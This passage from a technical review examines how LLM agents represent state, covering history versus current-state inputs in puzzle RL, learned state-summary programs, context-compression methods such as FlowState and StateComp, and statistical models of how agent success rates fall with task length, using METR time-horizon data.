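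Two language models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-3B, learned to choose one move at a time. They trained briefly on examples, then by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for solving the puzzle and 0 otherwise. Each model learned with three kinds of input: the starting board and a list of moves, every board and move so far, or the current board alone. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded on new puzzles of the same difficulty.

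| Model and puzzle | Starting board and moves | All boards and moves | Current board only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, Sudoku | 93.5 | 91.1 | 97.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, Sokoban | 2.3 | 57.4 | 76.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, Futoshiki | 0.1 | 44.4 | 75.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Sudoku | 0.0 | 83.0 | 86.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Sokoban | 1.0 | 43.6 | 89.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Futoshiki | 61.3 | 67.4 | 79.8 |

The middle column separates the benefit of seeing the boards from the benefit of removing the past. A model that sees only the starting board and the moves has all the information it needs, but it must work out the current board itself. Showing it the boards raises success by 38 percentage points on average, and removing the past adds another 19 points. An ideal learner would gain nothing from the second change, since it could ignore the old boards.

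The benefit of removing the history seems to come from learning by trial and error with rare rewards. When Yuan and Xie trained the models only on example solutions, Qwen2.5-3B did better with the history on Sudoku (62% against 51%) and Futoshiki (50% against 37%), and worse only on Sokoban. On puzzles harder than those in training, the benefit of removing the history was also less consistent, and was below four points in three of the six comparisons.

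Yuan and Xie also tested a Qwen3-4B model trained on the full history of boards and moves by hiding parts of its input. Without the current board, it solved almost nothing. With only the current board, its success rate fell from 89% to 39% on Sudoku and from 58% to 3% on Sokoban. They interpret these results as evidence that the model relied mainly on the current board. The Sokoban result fits that interpretation poorly, because removing the history hurt performance almost as much as removing the board. The model depended on the history, or at least on the input format used in training.

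### How far the puzzle results reach

Yuan and Xie did not let the models write out any reasoning. Models that were allowed to do so worked out future boards, a job the researchers wanted to leave to a separate system. The rule puts the models in the first column at a severe disadvantage, because they had to reconstruct the board without writing it down. A model that can write could keep its own copy of the board, much as the models in Delethink carry their results forward. The 75-point gap on Futoshiki therefore probably overstates what a typical reasoning model loses by working from its history.

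Another experiment suggests that reconstructing the board was only part of the difficulty. When Qwen3-4B received the true value of every move during training, instead of only whether it had solved the puzzle, the version that saw only the moves reached 55% on Futoshiki, and the version that saw the current board reached 65%.

The paper's title refers to a debate about whether reinforcement learning gives language models new abilities or only makes them more reliable at things they could already do occasionally. One measure of this is the share of puzzles a model solves at least once in 128 attempts. For Qwen3-4B on Futoshiki, training with the current board raised this share from 11% to 85%, while training with the list of moves raised it from 5% to 7%. This is good evidence that the choice of state can be the obstacle in such puzzles. It doesn't settle whether the choice of state also explains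 the limits of training on open-ended tasks, where nobody can give the model a complete state. For the state in such tasks, Yuan and Xie suggest using the current code and test results in programming, and the list of proved lemmas in mathematics.

### The cost of errors in the state

In the tests, a third language model updated the board after each move, replacing the game software used in training. Any mistake it made would mislead the model choosing the moves. Yuan and Xie give a bound that includes this error, for environments in which each action has a fixed result:

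$$J^*-J\le H\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}+H\,C\,\varepsilon_{\text{stat}}+2H^3\varepsilon_P.$$

Here $J^*$ is the best possible total reward, $J$ is the reward of the best policy found in training, and $H$ is the number of steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1. The first term covers incomplete optimisation. In the second, $\varepsilon_{\text{stat}}$ is the error in estimating how good each action is, and $C$ measures how much more often the best policy visits important states than the learner does. The last term contains $\varepsilon_P$, the largest probability that the state model gets an update wrong.

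An agent that uses its action history as the state avoids the last term, but its $C$ compares whole histories instead of states. This can make $C$ far larger when many histories lead to the same state. In a Sudoku with six blanks, for example, the first three correct moves can be made in 120 ways but lead to only 20 boards.

Yuan and Xie illustrate the difference with a combination lock. The agent must press the correct one of two buttons ten times in a row, and a mistake sends it back to the start. An agent that saw its position learned the combination within 30,000 training steps, while one that saw only its past presses had not opened the lock after 800,000.

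Their bound does not explain this result. It counts visits separately for each step, and an agent can reach position 5 at the earliest possible step only by pressing every correct button on the way. The same behavior therefore gives the same $C$ whether the agent uses positions or histories. A more likely explanation is that the agent that sees its position can reuse what it has learned about a position each time it returns there after a mistake.

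The factor $H^3$ comes from three sources. An error can happen at any of up to $H$ updates, so the probability that the state is wrong at a given step is at most $H\varepsilon_P$. A wrong state can change the estimated advantage of an action by up to $2H$. Multiplying these two bounds and summing over $H$ steps gives $2H^3\varepsilon_P$.

Since the total reward cannot exceed $H$, the bound is informative only when $\varepsilon_P$ is below $1/(2H^2)$, which is 0.5% for a 10-step task and 0.005% for a 100-step task. The bound is pessimistic because it assumes that a wrong state stays wrong and does as much damage as possible, but real agents can often observe the environment again. It still shows why a small error rate in state updates can matter on a long task.

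### Learning a program that updates the state

Yuan and Xie point out that shortening a history does not by itself produce a Markov state. Two histories with the same summary must also have the same possible futures, as in the causal states described earlier. For most agent tasks, nobody knows in advance which summary has this property.

Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents*, searched for suitable summaries automatically. Their agent, based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, chooses actions from a state that a short Python program $\phi$ maintains:

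$$s_t=\phi(s_{t-1},o_t,a_{t-1}).$$

The program combines the previous state with the latest observation $o_t$ and the action before it, much as a belief update does, and then discards them. The program runs without further calls to a language model.

The search begins with a program that accumulates the history. A language model proposes new programs by changing one existing program or combining two, and the agent tries each proposal on practice tasks. A program is acceptable if the agent keeps at least 90% of the success it has with the full history and reads less text than with the starting program. If a program fails, a language model compares its results with those of the full-history agent and suggests what is missing. The search allows up to three repairs. Among acceptable programs, the search favours higher success and shorter states.

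This requirement is weaker than preserving every prediction, or even every action. Chittepu and colleagues prove that the success rate drops by at most the average total variation distance between the two agents' action probabilities at each step, summed over all steps. But many tasks have several solutions, so an agent may act quite differently and succeed just as often. The resulting state is sufficient only for a particular agent and type of task.

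They tested the method on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, and ScienceWorld, a text game about school science. The search produced a separate program for each of ten types of task. The table gives the average number of tokens the agent read at each step and its success rate over three runs on new tasks.

| Task | Tokens, full history | Tokens, program | Success, full history | Success, program |
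|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | 281 | 82 | 99% | 96% |
| Look in light | 296 | 247 | 98% | 100% |
| Clean and place | 519 | 245 | 70% | 73% |
| Heat and place | 555 | 172 | 78% | 85% |
| Cool and place | 561 | 167 | 75% | 73% |
| Two objects | 430 | 402 | 92% | 89% |
| Lifespan | 260 | 136 | 86% | 92% |
| Forces | 394 | 412 | 64% | 69% |
| Classification | 395 | 169 | 44% | 46% |
| Genetics | 401 | 247 | 69% | 86% |

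The programs reduced the input by up to 71%. Over all 254 tasks, the agent succeeded 81.9% of the time with the programs and 80.2% with the full history. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a loss of 1.8 points to a gain of 5.3. A large average loss is therefore unlikely, but there were only 12 to 47 tasks of each type, so the experiment could have missed a substantial loss on one type.

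The search found almost no savings for "two objects" and "forces", where the programs just keep the last 40 steps. Episodes in "forces" last at most 40 steps, so that program keeps the full history. This result does not prove that the two tasks need a long history, because the search tried only a limited number of programs.

### What the programs keep

A state's content mattered more than its length. Chittepu and colleagues compared each program with a window of recent steps of about the same length. The programs did better by 10 percentage points overall and by about 25 in "pick and place" and "heat and place". In these tasks, the programs record which places the agent has already searched, and a short window soon loses that information.

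To find out which records the agent used, the researchers hid one type of information from it at a time while the program kept updating the full state. Hiding the record of progress lowered success by 36 points, and hiding the record of places searched lowered it by 29. In "clean and place", success fell from 73% to 4% when the agent could not see which objects were clean, because it kept cleaning the same object until time ran out. The agent never mentioned this record in its reasoning, so reading the reasoning would not have revealed the record's importance.

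Most of these histories were so short that saving a few hundred tokens per step has little practical value. The case for a compact state is stronger in BabyAI, a game with nine rooms and up to 576 steps. There the full history reached 27,500 tokens by the final step, while the program's state stayed at about 250. The state contained the agent's position, its direction, and where it had last seen its target.

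Chittepu and colleagues report no statistically significant difference in success between the two agents on this task (p = 0.18, 50 pairs of episodes). But with that test and sample size, a p-value of 0.18 means one agent succeeded in at least five more episodes than the other, a gap of at least 10 percentage points. The experiment is too small to show that the two agents do equally well.

The search also takes a lot of computation. It used nearly 6,000 practice episodes and 17.7 million tokens of language-model calls for the ten types of task, so it makes sense only for tasks that recur often. However, the programs can work with another agent. On ALFWorld, the average success of Qwen-3.5-397B changed by −1.5 points when it used programs that the search had developed for GPT-5.6 Luna, with a confidence interval from −5.9 to +2.5.

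### Details that become relevant later

The household and science games repeat the same kinds of task, so practice can reveal which details matter. In a new task, a detail may become relevant only after the agent has discarded it. *FlowState* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a traveller who books hotel A for $200 and asks the agent to reconsider if hotel B becomes cheaper. B's price later falls to $160. An agent that remembers only the booking and its price would switch, but cancelling A costs $80, so switching would bring the total to $240.

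A sufficient state had to include the cancellation fee from the moment of booking, because the fee could affect a later decision. Including it is hard in practice because whoever writes the summary has to anticipate that decision.

FlowState avoids this by keeping detailed records outside the context. The agent records requirements, facts, judgements and results as separate entries, linked to each other and to the original tool output. Its context contains the entries for the current request and an index with a short summary of each older entry. When an old entry seems relevant, the agent opens it and can follow its links at later steps. In the hotel example, it would open the old booking decision and follow the link to the cancellation terms.

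FlowState limits how much the model reads at each step, but it does not bound the agent's state. The agent's next action can depend on any stored record, so a Markov description of the whole system has to include the store, which keeps growing.

Li and colleagues tested it on MemoryArena, where later parts of a task depend on earlier ones. The table compares it with three alternatives that used the same language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. ZipAct replaces the history with a compact state, and the third column adds a keyword search over past records. The figures are progress scores, which give credit for partly completed tasks.

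| Task | Full context | ZipAct | ZipAct with search | FlowState |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 21.1 | 17.8 | 16.1 | 42.9 |
| Group travel | 3.1 | 3.8 | 4.3 | 12.6 |
| Mathematics | 50.4 | 50.7 | 53.1 | 55.5 |
| Physics | 72.5 | 68.5 | 61.2 | 74.0 |

FlowState used 43% fewer tokens than the full context and had the best score on all four tasks. The compact state did about as well as the full context on travel and mathematics and worse on the other two tasks. Adding a search did not reliably help, which suggests that storing old information helps little unless the agent looks for it at the right time.

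The gains in fully completed tasks are less impressive. Success rose from 0% to 5.3% in shopping and from 0.4% to 0.7% in travel. In physics it rose from 55% to 60%, but every success rate reported there is a multiple of 5%, which suggests that there were 20 tasks and that only one more was completed.

It is also unclear how much the original records contributed. In one variant, the agent saw all its old entries in full instead of opening them when needed. On shopping tasks, it used more than twice as many tokens and made slightly more progress, but had fewer complete successes. In another variant, simple rules created the old entries in place of the agent's own updates, and complete successes fell to zero. Both variants test how the agent writes and opens its entries. Deleting the links to the original tool output would test the argument about the cancellation fee more directly.

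### Deciding when to compress

An agent can also delay compression until it has finished with a detail. *StateComp* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an error message, which an agent needs in full while looking for a fault but may no longer need once it has recorded the cause. Whether the message is safe to compress therefore depends on both the message and the agent's current state.

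StateComp trains a classifier to make this judgement. To create training data, Wang and colleagues used a language model to label pairs of a past interaction and a later point in the same task. A pair counted as ready for compression only if the record up to the later point already contained whatever the agent would still need. This was true of 15,633 of the 244,526 pairs, or about 6%. While the agent works, the classifier rescores each past interaction at every checkpoint. When it marks at least four neighbouring interactions as ready, and together they contain at least 1,000 tokens, a language model replaces them with a summary, and the agent cannot recover the originals.

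StateComp reduced total tokens by 52% on 260 office, programming, security and web tasks, while the average reward barely changed, from 0.699 to 0.703. Wang and colleagues also compared several methods on 40 of these tasks, including windows that kept a fixed number of recent interactions and summaries made on a fixed schedule.

| Method | Reward (out of 100) | Tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 67.5 | 75.5 |
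| Window of 5 | 56.4 | 118.1 |
| Window of 10 | 62.1 | 79.4 |
| Window of 20 | 68.7 | 80.8 |
| Periodic summary, interval 3 | 60.5 | 88.6 |
| Periodic summary, interval 5 | 70.2 | 94.9 |
| StateComp | 71.5 | 43.8 |

The shortest window used 56% more tokens in total than the full history. Each call to the model was shorter, but an agent that forgets what it has done may have to do it again. Chittepu and colleagues report tokens per step, which would not show this kind of increase in total tokens.

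It is less clear whether StateComp works because it chooses the right moment to compress. On unseen tasks, the classifier scored a randomly chosen ready interaction above one that was not ready only 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of the benefit may come from compressing rarely and in large pieces. Replacing equally long stretches of history chosen at random would help separate the two effects. With only 40 tasks, differences of a few points in reward could also be due to chance. When another model used StateComp, its score fell by 13 points on the ten programming tasks and rose by 18 on the ten web tasks.

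### Whether instructions survive compression

Losing an instruction can be worse than losing a fact. An agent can reopen a drawer if it forgets what was inside, but if it forgets that a user asked it not to send any emails, it may have no reason to suspect that anything is missing. Wang and colleagues note that an early constraint may matter until the end of a task, but they do not test whether constraints survive in StateComp's summaries, which are supposed to include them.

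Two of the other methods mostly avoid the problem by leaving the original instructions uncompressed. Delethink restores the original question at every reset. Chittepu and colleagues give the agent its task separately from the state, which probably explains why hiding the program's own record of the goal made no measurable difference. This protects instructions given at the start, but not a request that a user adds halfway through or a rule that the agent finds in a document.

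FlowState records users' requirements and constraints as a separate type of entry. Li and colleagues also tested it on τ³-Bench, where an agent serves customers under the rules of an airline or a shop. The agent passed 78% of the airline tasks with FlowState, compared with 58% with the full context, and 82% of the shop tasks, compared with 74%. Having the full record is therefore not enough, since the agent that had it still failed 42% of the airline tasks. However, tasks can fail for many reasons, so these results do not isolate whether instructions survived. A direct test would introduce an instruction partway through a task, compress the history, and compare how often agents with the full and compressed histories violate it.

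## Whether an agent's failures on long tasks are memoryless

The simplest model of failure on long tasks is the one physicists use for radioactive decay. The agent has a constant hazard rate $\lambda$, so its chance of failing in the next minute does not depend on how far it has got. Its chance of completing a task of length $t$ then falls exponentially, like the waiting times in a continuous-time Markov chain:

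$$S(t)=e^{-\lambda t}=2^{-t/h},\qquad h=\frac{\ln 2}{\lambda}.$$

Here $h$ is the agent's half-life, the length of task it completes half the time. Each further half-life halves its success, and doubling a task's length squares it. To find the length $t_p$ that the agent completes with probability $p$, set $S(t_p)=p$ and solve:

$$t_p=h\,\frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}.$$

If an agent's failures are memoryless, it has an 80% chance of completing a task that lasts 0.223/0.693, or 0.32, half-lives. For a 99% chance, the task can last only 0.01005/0.693, or about 1/69, of a half-life. An agent that completes one-hour tasks half the time should therefore complete 19-minute tasks 80% of the time, but only 52-second tasks 99% of the time.

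### Ord's half-life

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) fitted this model to data from METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities. The data covered 170 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a person, so the hazard rate is the chance of failure per minute of human work, not per minute of the agent's running time. METR defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time.

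Ord drew one-parameter exponential curves over METR's charts for six agents and judged by eye that they fitted about as well as METR's two-parameter curves. The best agent at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The ratio is 0.25, while the exponential model predicts 0.32, and Ord attributes the difference to noise. But METR's paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), reports that 80% horizons were generally four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, while a constant hazard would make them 3.1 times shorter. The exponential model therefore errs in the same direction for many agents, although these errors are not independent evidence because the agents all attempted the same tasks.

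The model fits people worse. Ord reads METR's chart as showing that people complete 1.5-hour tasks about half the time and 12-hour tasks more than 20% of the time. Ord gives the model's prediction for 12 hours as 6.25%, but 12 hours is eight half-lives, so the prediction should be about 0.4%. The mismatch is therefore far larger than Ord's figure suggests.

Ord claimed only that the hazard was roughly constant on these tasks, and asked for a formal test. A computer could score every task, no task involved other agents, and resource limits were loose. It was unknown whether the model would hold for other kinds of work.

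### Letting the hazard change

The Weibull curve adds one parameter, $k$, to the exponential:

$$S(t)=e^{-(t/s)^k}.$$

The constant $s$ sets the timescale. The hazard is constant if $k=1$, falls over time if $k<1$ and rises if $k>1$. Hamilton (2026) fitted this curve to METR's data and found $k$ below 1 for every model, with values between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones and about 0.37 for people. Ord accepted this result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) and dropped the assumption of a constant hazard. The change matters most for tasks that need high reliability. With $k=0.6$, the 99% horizon is about 1/1,160 of the 50% horizon, compared with 1/69 under a constant hazard.

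However, the data do not establish that the Weibull curve is right. Hamilton found that it fitted better for seven models, while METR's log-logistic curve fitted better for another seven. Ord notes that the 99% horizon under the Weibull curve is a twentieth of that under the log-logistic curve. METR (2026) compared these curves and several others on groups of tasks left out of the fit, and most predicted about equally well. The best was a log-logistic curve with the same slope for every model. For Claude Opus 4.6, the choice among reasonable curves changed the 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of 2.

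### Easy tasks and hard tasks

The hazard measured across many tasks can fall even if it is constant within each task. Suppose half the tasks of every length are easy and half are hard. The agent has a 10% chance of failing in each hour of an easy task and a 50% chance in each hour of a hard one, however long it has been working.

| Task length (hours) | Success, easy | Success, hard | Success, all | Apparent chance of failing in the last hour |
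|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 50% | 70% | 30% |
| 2 | 81% | 25% | 53% | 24% |
| 3 | 73% | 13% | 43% | 19% |
| 4 | 66% | 6% | 36% | 16% |
| 8 | 43% | 0.4% | 22% | 11% |

The apparent hazard falls by almost two thirds because the agent fails most of the hard tasks early, so the tasks it has not yet failed are increasingly the easy ones. The 80% horizon in this example is 0.27 of the 50% horizon, close to the 0.25 measured for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, even though failures on each task are memoryless. Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote.

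Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that any Weibull curve with $k$ below 1, and any log-logistic curve whose 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon, could come from a mixture of tasks that each have a constant hazard. The same curves could also come from tasks whose hazards all rise. Hamilton's fits therefore describe how success falls across METR's tasks, but they are not evidence that an agent's hazard falls as it works on a task.

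Tasks of the same length seem to differ a great deal in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 METR tasks and 26 AI systems, up to Claude Mythos in May 2026, when METR's chart ended. If length alone determined the chance of success, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs should have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were.

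How much this spread matters for reliability is in dispute. Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, estimated that 80% horizons are about a tenth as long for a randomly chosen task as for one of typical difficulty. A statistician who works with METR replied that a similar model gave 80% horizons twice as long as METR's published ones. The reply suggests that part of the spread Moss found comes from tasks whose length METR had only estimated.

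### What repeated runs can reveal

Zhao uses repeated runs to tell the two explanations apart. In the example above, the agent succeeds twice in a row on a one-hour task with probability 0.81 if the task is easy and 0.25 if it is hard. The average is 0.53, the same as its success rate on two-hour tasks. These two rates match whenever each task has a constant hazard and the mix of difficulty is the same at every length. If hazards rise within tasks, the agent does worse on two-hour tasks than on pairs of one-hour runs, and if hazards fall, it does better.

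Zhao applied this idea to two overlapping releases of METR's data. In the main analyses, no model's 95% confidence interval for $k$ lay entirely below 1, so the evidence for falling hazards disappeared. Among the strongest models, the interval lay above 1 for nine of ten in the newer release and all five in the older one. But when Zhao kept only the tasks that people had completed under timed conditions, those counts fell to none of ten and three of five. The case for rising hazards therefore depends heavily on how METR estimated the length of the other tasks.

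It also depends on the assumption that the first hour of a two-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested this kind of assumption with Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model. The model had to compute each number in a chain from the one before, using coefficients listed in the prompt. The 24-step version of each chain was the first half of the 48-step version. Over 100 chains with eight runs each, the model got the first 24 steps right in 87% of runs when the task ended there, but in 72% when it went on to 48.

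Most of the difference came from the longer lists of coefficients, which added only 144 tokens to the prompt. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a larger drop of 31.5 percentage points on the first 48 steps when the task had 96. These were arithmetic exercises rather than agent tasks, but a two-hour programming task may likewise start with more code to read than a one-hour task. METR's data record only whether each run succeeded in the end, so we cannot tell from them whether the hazard rises during a task or longer tasks are harder throughout. Zhao recommends also recording whether a run is still correct at a fixed checkpoint.

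### Errors that breed errors

An agent's failures may not be memoryless, because its own mistakes can affect its chance of making later ones. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave language models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total, with no written reasoning allowed. All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than an even chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that chance would not have fallen below half until turn 69.

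To measure the effect of earlier mistakes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' previous answers with a history containing a chosen share of wrong answers. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as that share rose. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect after a correct history, but earlier errors still made them less accurate. The researchers call this self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to continue text also continues a pattern of mistakes.

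Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were not affected by earlier wrong answers, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to those answers, and the software had removed their earlier reasoning from the context. Reasoning does not seem to protect models in general. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that leaving failed attempts in the context lowered performance by 10–20% across 11 models and led to structurally similar errors. Feedback that an attempt was wrong did not remove the effect. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) also found that reasoning models were less accurate after more mistakes, but harder problems could have caused both the early and the late errors. *The Cost of Failure* (2026) controls for this by resuming runs of the household game ALFWorld from the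 same situation with the same number of actions left, and attributes a causal effect to the record of errors itself.

Self-conditioning can change an agent's success rate only on tasks where the agent can still succeed after a mistake. If any mistake is fatal, every run that can still succeed has no earlier errors to condition on, so a rising hazard must have another cause, such as a longer context.

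For a similar reason, falling accuracy within runs does not prove that the hazard rises. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tested nine older models and found that accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third, which Mittal interprets as a rising hazard. But the later figure includes runs that had already gone wrong, and these rarely recovered, so accuracy would fall even if the chance of a first error never changed. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, a constant failure rate per step fit success at different lengths better than the two alternatives Mittal tried.

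### Noticing and repairing errors

Agents can also survive mistakes by repairing them. Suppose that an agent on the right track makes an error at 2% of steps. At each later step it repairs the error with probability 0.3, fails for good with probability 0.1, and otherwise continues with the error. An observer who sees only whether the agent has failed cannot distinguish "on track" from "in error", and merging these two states creates memory. The hazard is zero at the first step, because the agent must make an error before it can fail. Within about ten steps it rises to 0.48% per step and stays there, so later failures are practically memoryless. The half-life is about 140 steps, compared with 34 for an agent for which every error is immediately fatal.

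The hazard would fall over a long run only if the agent became better at avoiding or repairing errors as it worked. *When to Intervene?* (2026) offers some evidence of this. In pairs of errors from the same run, agents repaired the later error 76% of the time if it was the same type as the earlier one, and 47.5% of the time otherwise. Agents may have learned from the first repair, or the types of error that recur may be easier to repair.

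The same study found that repairing only some errors helped little. Agents completed 60% of tasks when they repaired all their errors, 18% when they repaired only some and 21% when they repaired none. Easier tasks may account for part of the gap, but one unrepaired error often seems enough to make an agent fail the task.

An agent also has to notice a mistake before it can repair it. *ASIWorld* (2026) found that most agents in a survival game eventually recovered from explicit error messages, but overlooked steps when nothing prompted them. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), six agents operating computers seldom noticed their high-level mistakes without a hint, with awareness rates of 20% to 38% and average delays of 9 to 42 steps. With delays that long, the settling period in the example above could last for much of a task, and a short test might end before the damage showed.

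### From short tests to long deployments

Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of one-hour tasks in tests. The table uses a Weibull curve to extend this to longer tasks. The shape parameter of 0.6 is Ord's summary of Hamilton's fits, and 1.5 is about the median of Zhao's main estimates on the newer data.

| Hazard | Success at 8 hours | Success at 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Falling ($k=0.6$) | 69% | 38% |
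| Constant ($k=1$) | 43% | 1.5% |
| Rising ($k=1.5$) | 9% | Almost 0% |

The first and last rows could both be right, because Hamilton's curve describes a varied collection of tasks and Zhao's estimate describes a task of fixed difficulty. A company that gives an agent many different jobs may find that the success rate falls slowly with length across all jobs, but much faster when any one job is lengthened. If difficulty is mixed, retrying also helps less than the average success rate suggests, since an agent that has failed a task once is probably facing a hard one.

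The reason a hazard changes matters when deciding whether to restart an agent partway through a task. If the hazard is constant, restarting from a correct intermediate result does not change the chance of failing in the next hour. If the hazard rises because errors or inputs accumulate, a restart should help. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct value at step 24 and posed steps 25 to 48 as a new task, the error rate returned to that of a short task. In real work, somebody would first have to check the intermediate result. If the hazard falls because the agent has learned about its working environment, a restart discards that knowledge, as can careless compression of the agent's context.

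High reliability is even harder to extrapolate. METR (2026) considers 99% horizons impossible to estimate from its current tasks. Estimating them would take around 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. Even then, short tasks could miss failures that appear only in long runs. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) sorted the mistakes in failed runs by when they happened. Faulty tools and environments accounted for 14% of mistakes in the first third of a run and about 3% in the last third. Stopping too soon and failing to check the work appeared only in the last third, where they made up about 10% of mistakes.
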